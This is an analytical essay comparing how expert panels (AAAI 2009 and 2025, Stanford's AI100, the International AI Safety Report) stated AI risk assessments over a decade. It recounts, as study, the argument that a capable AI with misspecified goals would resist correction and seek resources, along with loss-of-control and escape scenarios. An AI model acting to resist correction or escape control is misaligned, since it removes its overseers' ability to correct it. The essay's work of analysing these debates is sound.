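# How expert panel reports on AI changed their stated assessments of risk, 2016 to 2026

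## What expert panels on AI are and how their statements can be compared

In 2016 a Stanford University panel found no cause for concern that artificial intelligence (AI) was an imminent threat to humankind. Ten years later its successor concluded that AI risks "once seen as pure science fiction are now emerging", according to the main takeaways listed in *AI100 longitudinal study examines how AI has entered the mainstream* (Smith, 2026).

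Both statements come from expert panel reports, in which a group of specialists convened by an institution gives a joint account of the state of a subject. Universities, learned societies, national academies, governments and the United Nations have all commissioned such reports on AI. A panel's stated risk assessment is what it writes about a danger in its report. This can differ from what the members privately believe, since they write to a brief and follow the rules of the institution that convened them. Those rules vary widely, so readers need to know them before comparing two reports.

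### Who picks the members, who pays, who reviews

A learned society is an association of researchers in one field, and its panels are the least formal kind. The Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI) held one in 2008 and 2009. *A Century Long Commitment to Assessing Artificial Intelligence and Its Impact on Society* (Grosz and Stone, 2018) reports that Eric Horvitz of Microsoft Research, then the AAAI's president, commissioned the panel, set its questions and chaired it with Bart Selman of Cornell University. Horvitz intended it mostly as a conversation within the field. A society generally pays for such a panel itself, and no outside body has to approve the text. Readers learn what some prominent researchers thought but have little way to tell how many others in the field would have agreed.

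Horvitz then designed a much longer version of the exercise, the One Hundred Year Study on Artificial Intelligence (AI100), which Stanford accepted in 2014. A gift from Horvitz and his wife Mary pays for it, according to GeekWire. A standing committee of specialists in computer science, sociology, ethics, economics and other fields runs the project and recruits a new study panel every five years to answer the same standing questions, according to the AI100 website. The first panel was instead asked to consider advances in AI over 15 years and their effect on daily life in North American cities. It had to work quickly, and Grosz, who chaired the standing committee, and Stone, who chaired the panel, concede that its 17 members were less varied in field and geography than they had wanted. The members brainstormed online, drafted their sections in one day in February 2016, revised them, and agreed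 on the main messages at a last meeting. Grosz and Stone don't mention a vote or an outside referee.

National academies work under far stricter rules. In the United States, a sponsor, often a federal agency, pays for a study, and staff of the National Academies of Sciences, Engineering, and Medicine agree with the sponsor on a written "statement of task" that limits what the committee may discuss. The academies choose the committee and, with some exceptions, exclude anyone with a relevant conflict of interest. The National Academies' *Disclosure of Conflicts of Interest* (2017) sets out this policy. Outside experts, anonymous to the committee, then review the draft. The academies ask them whether the evidence supports the findings and whether the committee kept to its task, not whether they agree with the findings. Every author must approve the final text, though a member may publish a dissent.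 The result is a consensus report, whose findings all its authors endorse. Workshop proceedings from the same publisher look similar but carry no such endorsement.

Two further rules, from the National Academies' *Principles and practices that guide our work*, affect comparison over time. The academies refuse projects for which there is too little evidence, so the lack of a report on a speculative danger may mean only that there was not enough evidence to study it. They also leave old reports online unrevised after the science has changed, so the presence of a 2017 finding on the website in 2026 is not evidence that the panel's members still agree with it.

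Governments and legislatures also set up commissions and committees. Commissions are publicly funded, and ministers or legislators appoint their members, who often include company executives and former officials as well as scientists. Parliamentary committees are made up of politicians, who question experts and then agree on a text, by majority vote if necessary. Neither kind of body has to send its draft to scientific referees, but both write for someone who is expected to act. In Britain, for example, the government normally replies to a select committee within two months. Their passages on danger usually lead up to recommendations and are best read with that in mind.

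The last kind is the intergovernmental evidence synthesis, which summarises published research, including disagreements, without requiring its authors to agree on a verdict. The main example in AI is the International AI Safety Report, a series that grew out of the 2023 AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park in England. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) wrote the second full edition. More than 30 countries and international organisations nominated advisers to comment on it. Australia nominated Liming Zhu, a research director at its national science agency, CSIRO (Department of Industry, Science and Resources, *International AI safety report 2026*, 2025). Civil society groups also reviewed the draft, as did companies whose products it assesses, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta. The writing team, led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, decided which comments to accept.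 Several governments support the work, most visibly Britain, whose AI Security Institute shares the secretariat with Mila, a research institute in Quebec.

The report does not bind the people or governments involved in it. The interim edition (Bengio, 2024) opened with a disclaimer that it did not represent the views of the chair, any individual author or any supporting government. The 2026 edition changed the wording to "does not necessarily represent". The chair has ultimate responsibility for the text in both editions, so citing a sentence from either as the position of 30 governments would be a mistake.

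The United Nations has its own scientific panel on AI, which has 40 members serving in a personal capacity and published a preliminary report in July 2026 (UN, 2026). Bengio co-chairs that panel too, with Maria Ressa, so agreement between the two series is somewhat weaker evidence than it would be if different people led them.

### The dangers at issue

Misuse is harm that people cause deliberately by using AI, for instance to run a scam, break into a computer network or get help with a biological weapon.

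Loss of control is a situation in which AI systems act outside anyone's control and people have no clear way to regain it. According to Bengio and colleagues, this requires systems that can undermine human control, tend to use that capability, and are deployed where they have the access to do damage.

Existential risk is the risk of human extinction or of permanent, drastic damage to humanity's prospects. The term describes how bad an outcome would be, whatever its cause. Misuse of AI or loss of control over it might cause such an outcome, although nearly all recorded misuse has been far less severe.

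Present harms are those that already affect people, often without anyone intending them. Discrimination is the usual example. The 2016 AI100 panel said that crime-prediction software may lead police to target innocent people.

A panel can grow more worried about one of these risks and not another because they depend on different things. Misuse requires a good enough tool and a person with bad intentions, and evidence of it accumulates case by case. Bengio and colleagues judged in February 2026 that AI systems did not yet have the abilities that loss of control requires. Discrimination can spread without any technical advance, as institutions hand more decisions to software. Bengio and colleagues could therefore write both that criminals and state-associated attackers were actively using AI in their operations and that current systems could not bring about a loss of control.

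A change in a panel's scope can look like a change in its assessment of risk. The 2025 edition of the International AI Safety Report covered bias, privacy, copyright and environmental effects. Bengio and colleagues left these out in 2026 to concentrate on risks from the most capable systems, and pointed to the UN panel for the wider concerns. Mentions of bias would therefore fall sharply between the two editions even if concern about it had not changed. Scope can also make concern appear to grow. The 2016 AI100 panel did not cover military AI because its brief was city life, whereas the 2026 panel made the use of AI in active conflicts one of its 12 takeaways.

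### Words for likelihood

In calibrated language, a published scale ties words such as "likely" to ranges of probability. The best-known scale is that of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the UN body that assesses climate research. *Guidance Note for Lead Authors of the IPCC Fifth Assessment Report* (Mastrandrea, Field and colleagues, 2010) defines it as follows.

| Term | Probability of the outcome |
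|---|---|
| Virtually certain | 99–100% |
| Very likely | 90–100% |
| Likely | 66–100% |
| About as likely as not | 33–66% |
| Unlikely | 0–33% |
| Very unlikely | 0–10% |
| Exceptionally unlikely | 0–1% |

The ranges overlap, so an outcome that is very likely is also likely, and the boundaries are deliberately fuzzy. Authors must not write "about as likely as not" to mean that they do not know. They use separate terms for how well founded a finding is, rating the evidence as limited, medium or robust and the agreement as low, medium or high. Where possible, they combine these two ratings into a level of confidence, from very low to very high. Confidence in a finding is separate from the likelihood of an outcome. For example, one can have very high confidence that a fair coin is about as likely as not to land heads.

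Michael Mastrandrea, who helped develop the scale, told Marketplace (2013) that people give very different answers when asked what "likely" means without a definition. Even with a published scale, two climate reports can use the same phrase in different senses. In one climate report, the National Academies reprinted an IPCC table in which "high confidence" meant about 8 chances in 10 of being correct, but Mastrandrea and colleagues told authors not to read confidence as a probability.

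AI panels have no common scale that ties words such as "likely" to probability ranges. Bengio and colleagues use "likely" and "plausible" in their summary without attaching ranges. They do give numbers where they have them, such as the median forecast in a survey of experts that AI would use 7.4% of US electricity by the end of 2030. They write that some experts find loss of control implausible and others think it likely enough to deserve attention. The climate panel's rules would probably lead to something similar. Where evidence is limited and agreement is low, Mastrandrea and colleagues tell authors to say so and assign no probability. Leaving out a number is therefore defensible, but if a later edition replaces "implausible" with "uncertain", readers can't work out how far the judgement has moved.

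The climate guidance also warns that groups tend to converge on a view and become overconfident in it, and that estimates can stay anchored to earlier versions more than the evidence justifies. Mastrandrea and colleagues suggest that each author write down an estimate before the discussion begins. AI100 panels could be anchored in this way because they compare developments with their predecessors' assessments, although having a new set of members every five years should reduce the risk.

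### Six questions to ask of every text

1. Which danger do the authors name? "An imminent threat to humankind" is one danger, or at least one level of severity. "Risks once seen as science fiction" could cover several.

2. Over what period? The 2016 AI100 panel looked ahead to 2030. Bengio and colleagues also took 2030 as the horizon for their forecasts of AI capabilities, but by then it was four years away. A word like "imminent" has no fixed length.

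3. How likely do they say it is? They may give a number, a calibrated word, an ordinary word or nothing.

4. On what evidence? Bengio and colleagues call the evidence robust for harms from AI-generated media and for cybersecurity. For dangers from future capabilities they rely on laboratory studies, modelling and theory. They also describe an evidence dilemma: waiting for clear evidence of a risk may leave too little time to act, while acting early may prove needless. The UN panel makes much the same point. Authors who take the dilemma seriously will print warnings on thinner evidence than a national academy would accept.

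5. How do they report disagreement? In a consensus report the reader sees what everyone could sign, in a synthesis more often the rival camps. The authors of the 2016 AI100 report deliberately gave little weight to positions they considered excessively optimistic or pessimistic, Grosz and Stone write, because they wanted a balanced and sober assessment. It also matters who is speaking. The remark that science "currently cannot guarantee" that AI will not cause catastrophic harm appears in the UN's press release as a quotation from Bengio, and a reader should not take it for the wording of a joint finding.

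6. What do they tell readers to do? The 2016 panel warned that poorly informed regulation which stifles innovation would be "a tragic mistake". Bengio and colleagues make no policy recommendations, as a matter of principle, so the lack of a call for action in their text is no measure of their concern.

The second question is easy to skip, and an invented example shows what that can cost. Suppose a panel wrote in 2016: "AI systems are very unlikely to escape human control within five years." Suppose its successor wrote at the end of 2026: "AI systems are likely to escape human control before the end of the century." A newspaper would report a reversal. Yet a person who put the chance at 1.5% a year on both occasions could have signed both sentences. The probability of at least one escape in *n* years is then 1 − 0.985ⁿ. Over five years that comes to about 7%, which is "very unlikely" on the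 climate panel's scale. Over the 74 years to the end of 2100 it comes to about 67%, just inside "likely". (The 1.5% is there for the arithmetic and is nobody's estimate.)

An estimate can also change while the wording stays the same. If the second panel had repeated the first one's sentence word for word, its members' estimate could still have risen from 0.1% to 2% a year, because the chance over five years would have stayed below 10%.

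## The AI researchers' association: its panels of 2009 and 2025

The AAAI, the learned society for AI researchers, has twice gathered prominent people to consider where their field was heading. The first panel met in 2009, seven years before Stanford's first report, and the second published its findings in March 2025. Two different presidents convened the panels to consider different questions, so a reader has to compare the texts one risk at a time.

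### The 2009 panel

Public interest in the "singularity" led to the first panel. In 1965 the mathematician I. J. Good had described an intelligence explosion, a hypothetical runaway process in which AI systems design ever more capable successors. Vernor Vinge, a computer scientist and novelist, later used the word singularity for the moment when people create machines smarter than themselves and are no longer central to events. By 2009 the inventor Ray Kurzweil was promising that it would bring longer lives and great wealth, and a new Singularity University had begun offering courses. In *Scientists Worry Machines May Outsmart Man* (The New York Times, 2009), Horvitz, who commissioned the panel, said that his field would sooner or later have to make "some sort of statement or assessment". He compared the technologists' ideas to the Rapture, the Christian belief that the faithful will rise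 to heaven.

According to the AAAI's page on the study, the panel was to consider the nature and timing of possible successes in AI, respond to fears about losing control of machines, and think about guidelines for research. Horvitz and Selman co-chaired the panel, which had 23 other members, among them Andrew Ng, Tom Mitchell and Sebastian Thrun. After some months of email and phone calls, 19 of the 25 met on 21 and 22 February 2009 at Asilomar, a conference centre on the Californian coast.

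Molecular biologists met at Asilomar in 1975 to discuss the dangers of recombinant DNA, during a moratorium on some of their own experiments. Horvitz and Selman (2009), in *AAAI Presidential Panel on Long-Term AI Futures*, wrote that they chose the same site partly for that association, but that the two meetings were otherwise different. The biologists had faced an urgent problem, they wrote, whereas AI had advanced gradually, at a pace its own researchers openly called somewhat disappointing.

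One of the panel's three subgroups, chaired by David McAllester, covered pace, concerns and control, and reviewed popular fears. Horvitz and Selman reported in August 2009 "overall skepticism" about an intelligence explosion, a coming singularity and "the large-scale loss of control of intelligent systems". The subgroup suggested that researchers tell people outside the field about the "low likelihood" of these outcomes, explain why scientists felt comfortable, and direct attention to nearer problems that people could act on. The panelists also felt that more research on understanding and verifying the behaviour of complex systems would be valuable for minimising unexpected outcomes.

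Horvitz and Selman did not say what probability or time period they meant by "low likelihood". They gave little of the reasoning that they wanted scientists to share, beyond remarks on the field's slow progress. Some panelists asked for a better definition of "intelligence explosion", and the chairs expected technical work on its possible forms to show how likely each was. Both points fit poorly with the advice to tell the public straight away that the likelihood was low.

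The word "overall" also covered some disagreement. McAllester told the blog Computational Complexity, in *The Singularity* (2009), that he expected an "AI chain reaction", in which a computer repeatedly turns itself into a better one. He would not commit to a date, but he thought the singularity could come within a couple of decades and would definitely come eventually. McAllester, the panel's chair for control, could still have agreed with the whole interim report if the panel had only the next few years in mind, but nobody can tell whether it did, because no period was stated.

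The New York Times gave a rather different impression of the meeting, describing scientists who were "impressed and alarmed" by advances in AI and were debating whether to limit some research. It reported that they generally discounted highly centralised superintelligence but agreed that robots able to kill autonomously already existed or soon would. A month later, Horvitz and Selman proposed no limits on research and mentioned weapons only as one area in which people might someday hand high-stakes decisions to machines.

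Milind Tambe's subgroup dealt with nearer-term problems. Its original title was "Potentially Disruptive Advances: Nature and Timing", but the interim report lists it under "Shorter-Term Challenges" and doesn't forecast when any disruptive advance might arrive. The subgroup wanted work on privacy, on cooperation between people and machines, and on systems that could explain their reasoning. It also discussed misuse. Horvitz and Selman knew of no one who had yet used AI advances maliciously, but they found such cases easy to imagine, such as malware that studies a person or an organisation for a long time and then secretly takes costly actions. They recommended research on security, cryptography and intrusion detection "in advance of evidence of such criminal efforts".

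Nobody had observed either danger, but the panel offered reassurance only about loss of control. It advised research on that danger as well, and early preparation for misuse. Perhaps the members could see how the computer viruses of 2009 might lead to more intelligent ones, but not how an intelligence explosion might come about.

The third subgroup, under David Waltz, considered ethics and law. It asked who should pay when an autonomous system causes unforeseen damage, and how people are affected by machines that appear to care about them. Horvitz had recently built such a machine, a voice-based system that asked patients about their symptoms and gave sympathetic replies.

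No final report seems to have followed. The panelists gave an hour-long public briefing in July 2009, listed in the conference programme as IJCAI's *AAAI Study on Long-Term AI Futures* (2009), and The New York Times expected a report later that year. The August text was labelled interim. When a book on the singularity reprinted it three years later as Horvitz and Selman's *Interim Report from the Panel Chairs* (2012), the abstract still stated that the final report "has not yet been issued". The AAAI's page now links only to the chairs' report, the briefing slides and the newspaper article. The surviving record of the 25 participants' views is therefore a summary by the two chairs.

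The book's editors invited replies to the reprint, and Vinge's was friendly. Itamar Arel thought the panel reflected the field's disappointment at the lack of a breakthrough, but that one might still come fairly soon. He wrote that dismissing the scenarios "may prove one day to be a historical mistake of epic proportions". He named deep machine learning, then still a niche, as an example of promising work.

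### Selman's account of what changed

Selman later described how opinion had changed. His slides are undated, but he compares the panel with the mood "5 years later", so they can't be much later than 2014. They date from 4 January 2015, when he spoke in a session with the same title, according to the programme in the Future of Life Institute's *AI safety conference in Puerto Rico* (2015).

According to Selman in *Intelligence Explosion*, the general feeling in 2009 was that developments needed careful study but that there was "no high urgency for immediate action". Panelists found the warnings from outside the field too alarmist. By 2015 "a good fraction" of AI researchers felt differently, because progress seemed to be accelerating dramatically.

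He gave machine perception as the main reason. For more than fifty years, researchers had written programs for planning, search and reasoning on the assumption that something else would supply a description of the surroundings, but nothing did so reliably. Even Stanley, the self-driving car that Thrun's team built in 2005, drove "blind", in Selman's word. Once computers began to see and hear, engineers could connect the older programs to the world, and several decades of work became useful at about the same time.

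The improvement in perception came largely from deep learning, which trains neural networks with many layers on large amounts of data. Selman said that the core ideas dated from the mid-1980s and had needed several orders of magnitude more computing power and data. Researchers had not anticipated the advance, and many had moved away from neural networks. He added that Google, Facebook and Baidu were investing in the field on an unprecedented scale.

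Selman's recollection differs slightly from the text he signed in 2009. "No high urgency" is about when to act, while "low likelihood" is about whether something will happen. A judgement of "no high urgency" is easier to revise without admitting a mistake. But whichever phrase is closer to what researchers thought, if they failed to foresee the main advance of the next five years, their comfort in 2009 rested on a poor forecast of their own field.

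No count supports his "good fraction". He was speaking at a conference about the future of AI, where that afternoon's session also featured Elon Musk and Nick Bostrom, a philosopher known for his warnings about superintelligence. Other panelists had changed their views less. In *How To Create an Intelligence Explosion*, Dietterich (2015) rejected the comparison with a nuclear chain reaction as "not an accurate depiction of the risks of AI".

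Selman saw no consensus on what to do. He thought researchers might agree to ban autonomous lethal drones, but that restricting the underlying technology would be much harder because the same techniques are used in self-driving cars and share trading. He preferred safeguards inside the systems, such as provable limits on behaviour or a separate AI module that monitors the system as it runs. The 2009 panel had also been interested in verification, but with a less definite purpose.

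### Ethics and safety in the 2025 report

Francesca Rossi of IBM, the AAAI's president from 2022 to 2025, wanted an account of where AI research was going, with danger as one subject among many. She chose 24 researchers, seven of whom had been on the 2009 panel, and worked with them from summer 2024 to spring 2025 through monthly calls and a full-day meeting. The resulting report, AAAI (2025), has 17 chapters, each on one topic and with its own chair or chairs. Rossi writes that members discussed, commented on and contributed to the chapters, but she mentions no vote, so each chapter is probably best credited mainly to its chair or chairs.

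Vincent Conitzer of Carnegie Mellon University and Stuart Russell of the University of California, Berkeley, chaired the chapter on ethics and safety. Neither had been on the 2009 panel. Selman's slides cite Russell's argument for building safety into AI from the start. The first takeaway in Conitzer and Russell's chapter is that rapid progress has made the risks more urgent and more interconnected, and that "we currently lack technical and regulatory mechanisms to address them".

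Conitzer and Russell write that their colleagues had been reluctant to discuss the distant future because AI had gone through several "winters", periods of disappointment after researchers promised too much, and other computer scientists often viewed the field with scepticism. Many machine learning researchers avoided the term "artificial intelligence". The community learned not to speculate, and philosophers such as Bostrom did so instead. Members of the 2009 panel complained that futurists and novelists dwelt on radical outcomes, but by Conitzer and Russell's account researchers had left that subject to outsiders, partly to protect their reputation. The panel's scepticism may therefore have reflected professional habit as well as evidence.

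People who worried about AI then mostly split into two camps. One considered what would happen if machines became more capable than people at everything. Conitzer and Russell quote Alan Turing, who wrote in 1951 that "we should have to expect the machines to take control", and set out the argument in three steps. People find it hard to specify objectives correctly. King Midas, for example, got exactly what he asked for and starved. A very capable system would therefore probably pursue something its makers did not want. Since staying in operation and acquiring resources help with almost any objective, such a system would have reason to resist correction.

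The other camp concentrated on harms that had already begun, such as unfair discrimination. Some of its members suspected companies of talking up the risk of extinction to make their products seem important and to distract from present damage. Conitzer and Russell doubt that a company gains much from saying its technology could end humanity, though they grant that a sense of inevitability can prevent any effective response. They consider the split artificial because AI can be unsafe today, and because building a system with a significant chance of wiping out humanity would be unethical as well as unsafe.

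They then write that recent advances have left "at least some lines of futuristic thought no longer being futuristic". They are referring specifically to thought about how to keep AI systems safe and make them do what people want. Their example is a method in which developers guide a model with English sentences, one of which tells it to choose the answer most like what a wise and peaceful person such as Gandhi might say. They write that most AI researchers would have laughed at this idea five years earlier, but they also call current methods of this kind extremely brittle.

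Horvitz and Selman knew of no cases of AI misuse in 2009, but Conitzer and Russell describe real cases. These include romance scammers who use AI to change their faces during live video calls and a man who planned a bombing with help from ChatGPT. They also report that autonomous weapons "have arrived in force", and they cite a demonstration in which researchers made an AI system propose highly toxic molecules simply by reversing the sign of its objective.

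The two panels' assessments of loss of control are harder to compare. Conitzer and Russell call it the "obvious consequence" of making machines more capable than people, but they give no probability or date, and their research questions include what the early warning signs might be. The association's stated assessment went from "low likelihood" in 2009 to no stated likelihood in 2025. This is a clear change in tone, but it is not a finding that loss of control is likely.

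Both panels asked for research on verification. The 2009 panel considered it worth pursuing, but in 2025 Conitzer and Russell asked whether anyone can formally verify that a system meets safety requirements, "or is this hopeless in the age of neural networks?" Neural networks, which Selman credited with the field's sudden progress, had also made verification, the panel's favourite safeguard, look much harder.

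### Doubts about scaling in the same report

The report has a separate chapter on artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches or exceeds skilled people at most cognitive tasks, although experts don't agree on a definition. Journalists paid most attention to one survey result from this chapter. According to The Decoder's article *Most AI researchers are skeptical about language models achieving AGI*, 76% of respondents thought scaling up current approaches was unlikely or very unlikely to produce AGI. Scaling means training similar systems with more computing power and data.

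This is consistent with the urgency of the safety chapter, though some people will take it as a reason to relax. The dangers that Conitzer and Russell describe in most detail, such as scams that use a convincing fake face and drones that find targets, do not depend on AGI.

The 76% judged only one route to AGI, scaling, and did not say that AGI would never arrive. Many respondents had another route in mind, since 62% of those who answered the question thought that at least half of the techniques needed for human-level reasoning would have to be symbolic, meaning that they work with explicit rules and logic. Alan Mackworth, who served on both panels and chaired the chapter on embodied AI (robots and other systems with bodies), sees "no intrinsic obstacles" so far to machines that equal or surpass people. Somebody who holds this view can doubt scaling and still worry about what comes after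 it. The 76% were also judging the systems of early 2025 or before, and AI has advanced considerably since.

Russell holds both positions. TechSpot's *Most AI experts say chasing AGI with more compute is a losing strategy* repeats his remark to New Scientist that the vast investments in scaling "always seemed to me to be misplaced" because nobody was making a comparable effort to understand what was going on. For him the two views support each other. If developers make systems more capable by adding computing power, without knowing why they work, they may fail to reach AGI and still build something they can't control.

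Other answers give a mixed picture of how worried respondents were. The Decoder reports that 70% opposed halting research until safety mechanisms were in place, while 82% wanted public control of any AGI that private companies developed. The forum post *Teun van der Weij's Shortform* adds that 77% prioritized designing systems with an acceptable balance of risk and benefit over pursuing AGI directly. Opposition to a pause is therefore weak evidence that respondents thought the technology was safe.

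The safety chapter gives the judgement of its chairs, while the 76% figure comes from survey respondents. Gizmodo's *AI Experts Say We're on the Wrong Path to Achieving Human-Like AI* merged the two by attributing the survey result to "a panel of hundreds of artificial intelligence researchers". It also replaced "unlikely" with a statement that scaling "will not be sufficient".

### How many people answered the survey

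Rossi wanted the opinion of the entire AAAI community and got 475 respondents. About 20% were students, 67% gave academia as their main affiliation, and 53% were in North America. They were not a random sample, because they chose whether to respond and which themes to answer. Mackworth warns readers of his chapter to keep that selection bias in mind.

His chapter reports that 31% of respondents answered its questions. The safety chapter gives no such figure, but its percentages suggest that 160 people answered. Eight of the chapter's nine percentages with two decimal places correspond to a whole number of people out of 160. For example, the 49.38% who named responsibility as a pressing concern would be 79 people. The only other total up to 475 that fits those eight equally well is 320, but then all eight counts would have to be even, which is unlikely. The ninth percentage, 57.86%, fits 92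 out of 159, so one person may have skipped that question. The same method gives 167 respondents for the chapter on AI agents.

| Theme | Basis of the estimate | People who answered | Share of the 475 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reasoning | Share given in the chapter | About 260 | 55% |
| AI agents | Calculated from percentages | 167 | 35% |
| Ethics and safety | Calculated from percentages | 160 | 34% |
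| Embodied AI | Share given in the chapter | About 147 | 31% |

The safety chapter reports that 67.5% of those who answered found its subject relevant or very relevant to their research, and describes this as a sign of broad recognition. That is 108 people. The true share among all 475 would be 23% if everyone who skipped the theme found it irrelevant, and 89% if they all found it relevant. People who care about safety were presumably more likely to answer, so the published figure is probably too high.

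The results in that chapter also don't show how likely respondents thought a loss of control was, so they can't confirm or refute what Conitzer and Russell write about machines taking control. Respondents most often named misinformation as a pressing ethical challenge (75%), followed by privacy (59%), and 56% wanted the two camps to coordinate better after their long-standing quarrel.

Gizmodo and TechSpot attribute the 76% figure on scaling to all 475 respondents. If the share of respondents who answered the AGI questions was similar to the shares in the table, between 147 and about 260 people answered them. The 76% would still be a large majority, but only of the people who chose to answer those questions.

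Even with these faults, the survey is more informative than the 2009 panel's report. Horvitz and Selman published no counts, so the "overall skepticism" they described could have been the view of 24 of the 25 members or of 13.

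## Stanford's One Hundred Year Study: the reports of 2016, 2021 and 2026

The AAAI's two panels met sixteen years apart and answered different questions. Stanford's One Hundred Year Study allows a closer comparison because one institution has published a report every five years and, since 2021, has asked each panel the same standing questions. The 2016 report is harder to compare with the later ones because Peter Stone's panel wrote it before those questions existed.

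### How AI100 sets its questions and picks its panels

According to AI100, Horvitz proposed a century-long study because the 2009 panel's questions had proved too large for a single study. At least three of the seven members of the standing committee that oversaw the first report had been on the 2009 panel: Horvitz, Tom Mitchell and Alan Mackworth. Milind Tambe, who had led the 2009 subgroup on nearer-term problems, joined the new study panel.

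The committee had expected to spend several years choosing a topic and recruiting people from the social sciences and humanities. Grosz and Stone write that within a few months, AI was entering daily life and attracting public attention too quickly to wait that long. The committee wrote the panel's brief in the summer of 2015, the panel began work that autumn, and the report came out in September 2016. Before settling on life in a typical North American city in 2030, the committee considered a general survey of the field and a close study of one technology or one application, such as healthcare. It chose cities because many AI technologies were likely to come together there, and North America because the panel had no time to study how much cities differ around the world.

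For each report, the committee invites a chair, who helps it select the other members. Its first choice for the second report was Michael Littman, a computer scientist at Brown University. Stone had joined the committee by then, and in The Brown Daily Herald's *AI100 report hones in on latest social, ethical issues around artificial intelligence* (2021) he attributed the choice to Littman's expertise, his wish to reach the public and his ability to "reconcile different views and perspectives". A chair with that ability is likely to produce a text that every member can accept, though perhaps a milder one than some would write alone.

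The standing committee also comments on the drafts. In AI100's *Artificial Intelligence and Life in 2030* (2016), the panel thanked Grosz for mediating between "two large, very passionate committees". Iyad Rahwan of the Max Planck Institute for Human Development in Berlin, a member of the 2026 panel, described a similar process in hpd's interview *KI ist zu einer prägenden Kraft unserer Welt geworden* ("AI has become a defining force of our world", 2026). Some of the authors met at a conference in Singapore, and they made most progress at a writing workshop in Oxford early in 2026. Many rounds of comments followed from colleagues, including the standing committee. The committee that sets the questions and chooses the chair therefore also helps shape the answers. The US National Academies, by contrast, send drafts to anonymous outsiders.

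Panel membership changed almost completely from one report to the next. Julie Shah of MIT was the only person to serve in both 2016 and 2021, when the panels had 17 members each. *Stanford's 100-year AI study says scaling is running out of road* (Constantin, 2026) lists Toby Walsh, who also served in 2021, Peter Norvig and Sara Hooker among the 12 members of the 2026 panel. Differences between reports can therefore result from new membership as well as from members changing their views.

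Littman's panel answered 14 questions, as Brown University (2021) reported. Twelve were standing questions, and the other two came from AI100-funded workshops, one on systems that predict people's behaviour and one on AI in caring for people. The 2026 panel kept much the same design, with twelve standing questions and two "deep dives", according to *AI Goes Mainstream* (2026) from Stanford HAI, which administers the study. The tenth standing question, as listed in Schwartz Reisman Institute's *New report from AI100 Study Panel examines biggest promises*, is "What are the most pressing dangers of AI?" A panel that takes "pressing" literally can leave out dangers its members consider very grave but distant.

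### 2016: no imminent threat

Stone and his 16 colleagues examined eight parts of city life: transport, home robots, healthcare, education, low-resource communities, public safety, employment and entertainment. For each, they described the previous 15 years and looked ahead to 2030.

In its executive summary, the 2016 panel found no cause for concern about a threat to humankind, in contrast to "the more fantastic predictions for AI in the popular press". Its reason was that nobody had developed machines with "self-sustaining long-term goals and intent" or was likely to in the near future. The panel instead expected increasingly useful applications between then and 2030.

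This argument depends on the undefended assumption that AI could threaten humankind only if machines had lasting goals of their own. People can do great damage with machines that have no such goals. The panel acknowledged misuse elsewhere, but its reassurance about humankind did not take military AI into account, because it had excluded that subject from its study. It added that it did not mean to play down "potentially destabilizing developments" in warfare.

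The executive summary gives no dates for "imminent" or "near future" and makes no claim about the threat after 2030. A panel member who expected dangerous machines in 2060 could therefore have agreed with all of it.

The report's overview makes two other claims. The panel did not think it likely that near-term systems would "autonomously choose to inflict harm on people". This claim is about as cautious as the summary, and it is also about what a machine chooses to do. The panel also wrote, with no time limit, that unlike in the movies, there was "no race of superhuman robots on the horizon or probably even possible".

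Perhaps the members were thinking only of Hollywood's robots. If they meant superhuman machines in general, the sentence is hard to reconcile with their definition of intelligence six pages later. They placed calculators, animal brains and human brains on one spectrum, and wrote that a calculator differs from a human brain in "scale, speed, degree of autonomy, and generality", not in kind. On that view, building a machine further along the spectrum than humans might be difficult, but it isn't clear why it would probably be impossible.

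The panel had better support for its short-term judgement. It found no "general purpose" AI among the approaches it considered. Each application took years of research and careful construction for one task. Grosz and Stone made the same point in 2018, writing that a general-purpose AI that could make any device more intelligent "remains science fiction". They explained that driving a car and folding laundry require very different algorithms, so it is a mistake to assume that a system that can do the first could also learn the second. This description was accurate for the systems of 2016, and it gave a reason to doubt that any of them would soon get out of control.

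The panel did stress other dangers. AI could replace taxi and truck drivers, but more often it would take over single tasks within a job. New jobs would appear, but these were harder to imagine than the ones that would disappear. Unequal access to the computing power and data behind AI might widen existing inequalities. Preventing the data behind AI decisions from causing racial or other discrimination remained "a deep technical challenge", although the panel thought well-made tools might also detect and reduce human bias. The panel also worried about privacy and about people spending less time with each other, and it asked who would be responsible when a self-driving car crashed.

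It also treated fear of AI as a danger. If society met the technology mainly with suspicion, the panel wrote, the resulting missteps would slow development or drive it underground, and hinder research on safety and reliability. In a highlighted marginal note, the panel warned that poorly informed regulation would be a "tragic mistake". In the body of the overview, it applied those words to "inappropriate regulatory activity" and called poorly informed regulation only "counterproductive". The stronger wording matters because, according to Grosz and Stone, the marginal notes contain the panel's main messages.

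The panel nonetheless asked for more AI expertise at every level of government and more money for research on fairness, security and privacy. Grosz and Stone add that it wanted independent academics, officials and journalists to be able to examine AI systems, by reverse engineering if necessary. When the two later listed ten of the report's most important messages, they left out the sentence about an imminent threat to humankind, which may have mattered less to the panel than to its critics.

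### Russell, Tegmark and Etzioni

Stuart Russell, who would later chair the AAAI's safety chapter with Vincent Conitzer, accepted that AI was not an imminent threat but rejected the implication that it posed no long-term risk. Max Tegmark, an MIT physicist and a founder of the Future of Life Institute, objected to what the panel had written about superhuman AI. Oren Etzioni, who ran the Allen Institute for AI and had co-written the report, defended it.

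Russell objected to what readers would infer from the executive summary. His objection does not contradict its wording, which is about the near future. A doctor who tells a smoker that his life is under no imminent threat may be telling the truth, but the smoker will probably get the wrong idea. Tegmark disputed the wording more directly, because in the sentence about superhuman robots the panel made a claim about what is possible at all.

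Etzioni addressed the wider argument in "No, the Experts Don't Think Superintelligent AI Is a Threat to Humanity", published in *MIT Technology Review* in September 2016. He had asked fellows of the AAAI, a group of its most distinguished members, when they expected superintelligence, and eighty answered. He used Bostrom's definition of superintelligence as an intellect much smarter than the best human brains in practically every field.

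| When will we achieve superintelligence? | Share of the 80 fellows |
|---|---|
| Within 10 years | 0% |
| In 10 to 25 years | 7.5% |
| In more than 25 years | 67.5% |
| Never | 25% |

Etzioni combined the last two groups and concluded that 92.5% of the fellows placed superintelligence beyond the foreseeable horizon. He also complained that predictions of doom leave out the good that AI can do, such as preventing medical errors and car accidents.

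Russell and Allan Dafoe, a political scientist then at Yale, replied in the same magazine that November with "Yes, We Are Worried About the Existential Risk of Artificial Intelligence". They argued that the case for concern had never depended on superintelligence being close. Etzioni had asked the fellows when they expected superintelligence, and someone who expects a dangerous technology in thirty years may well want researchers to start on the problem now.

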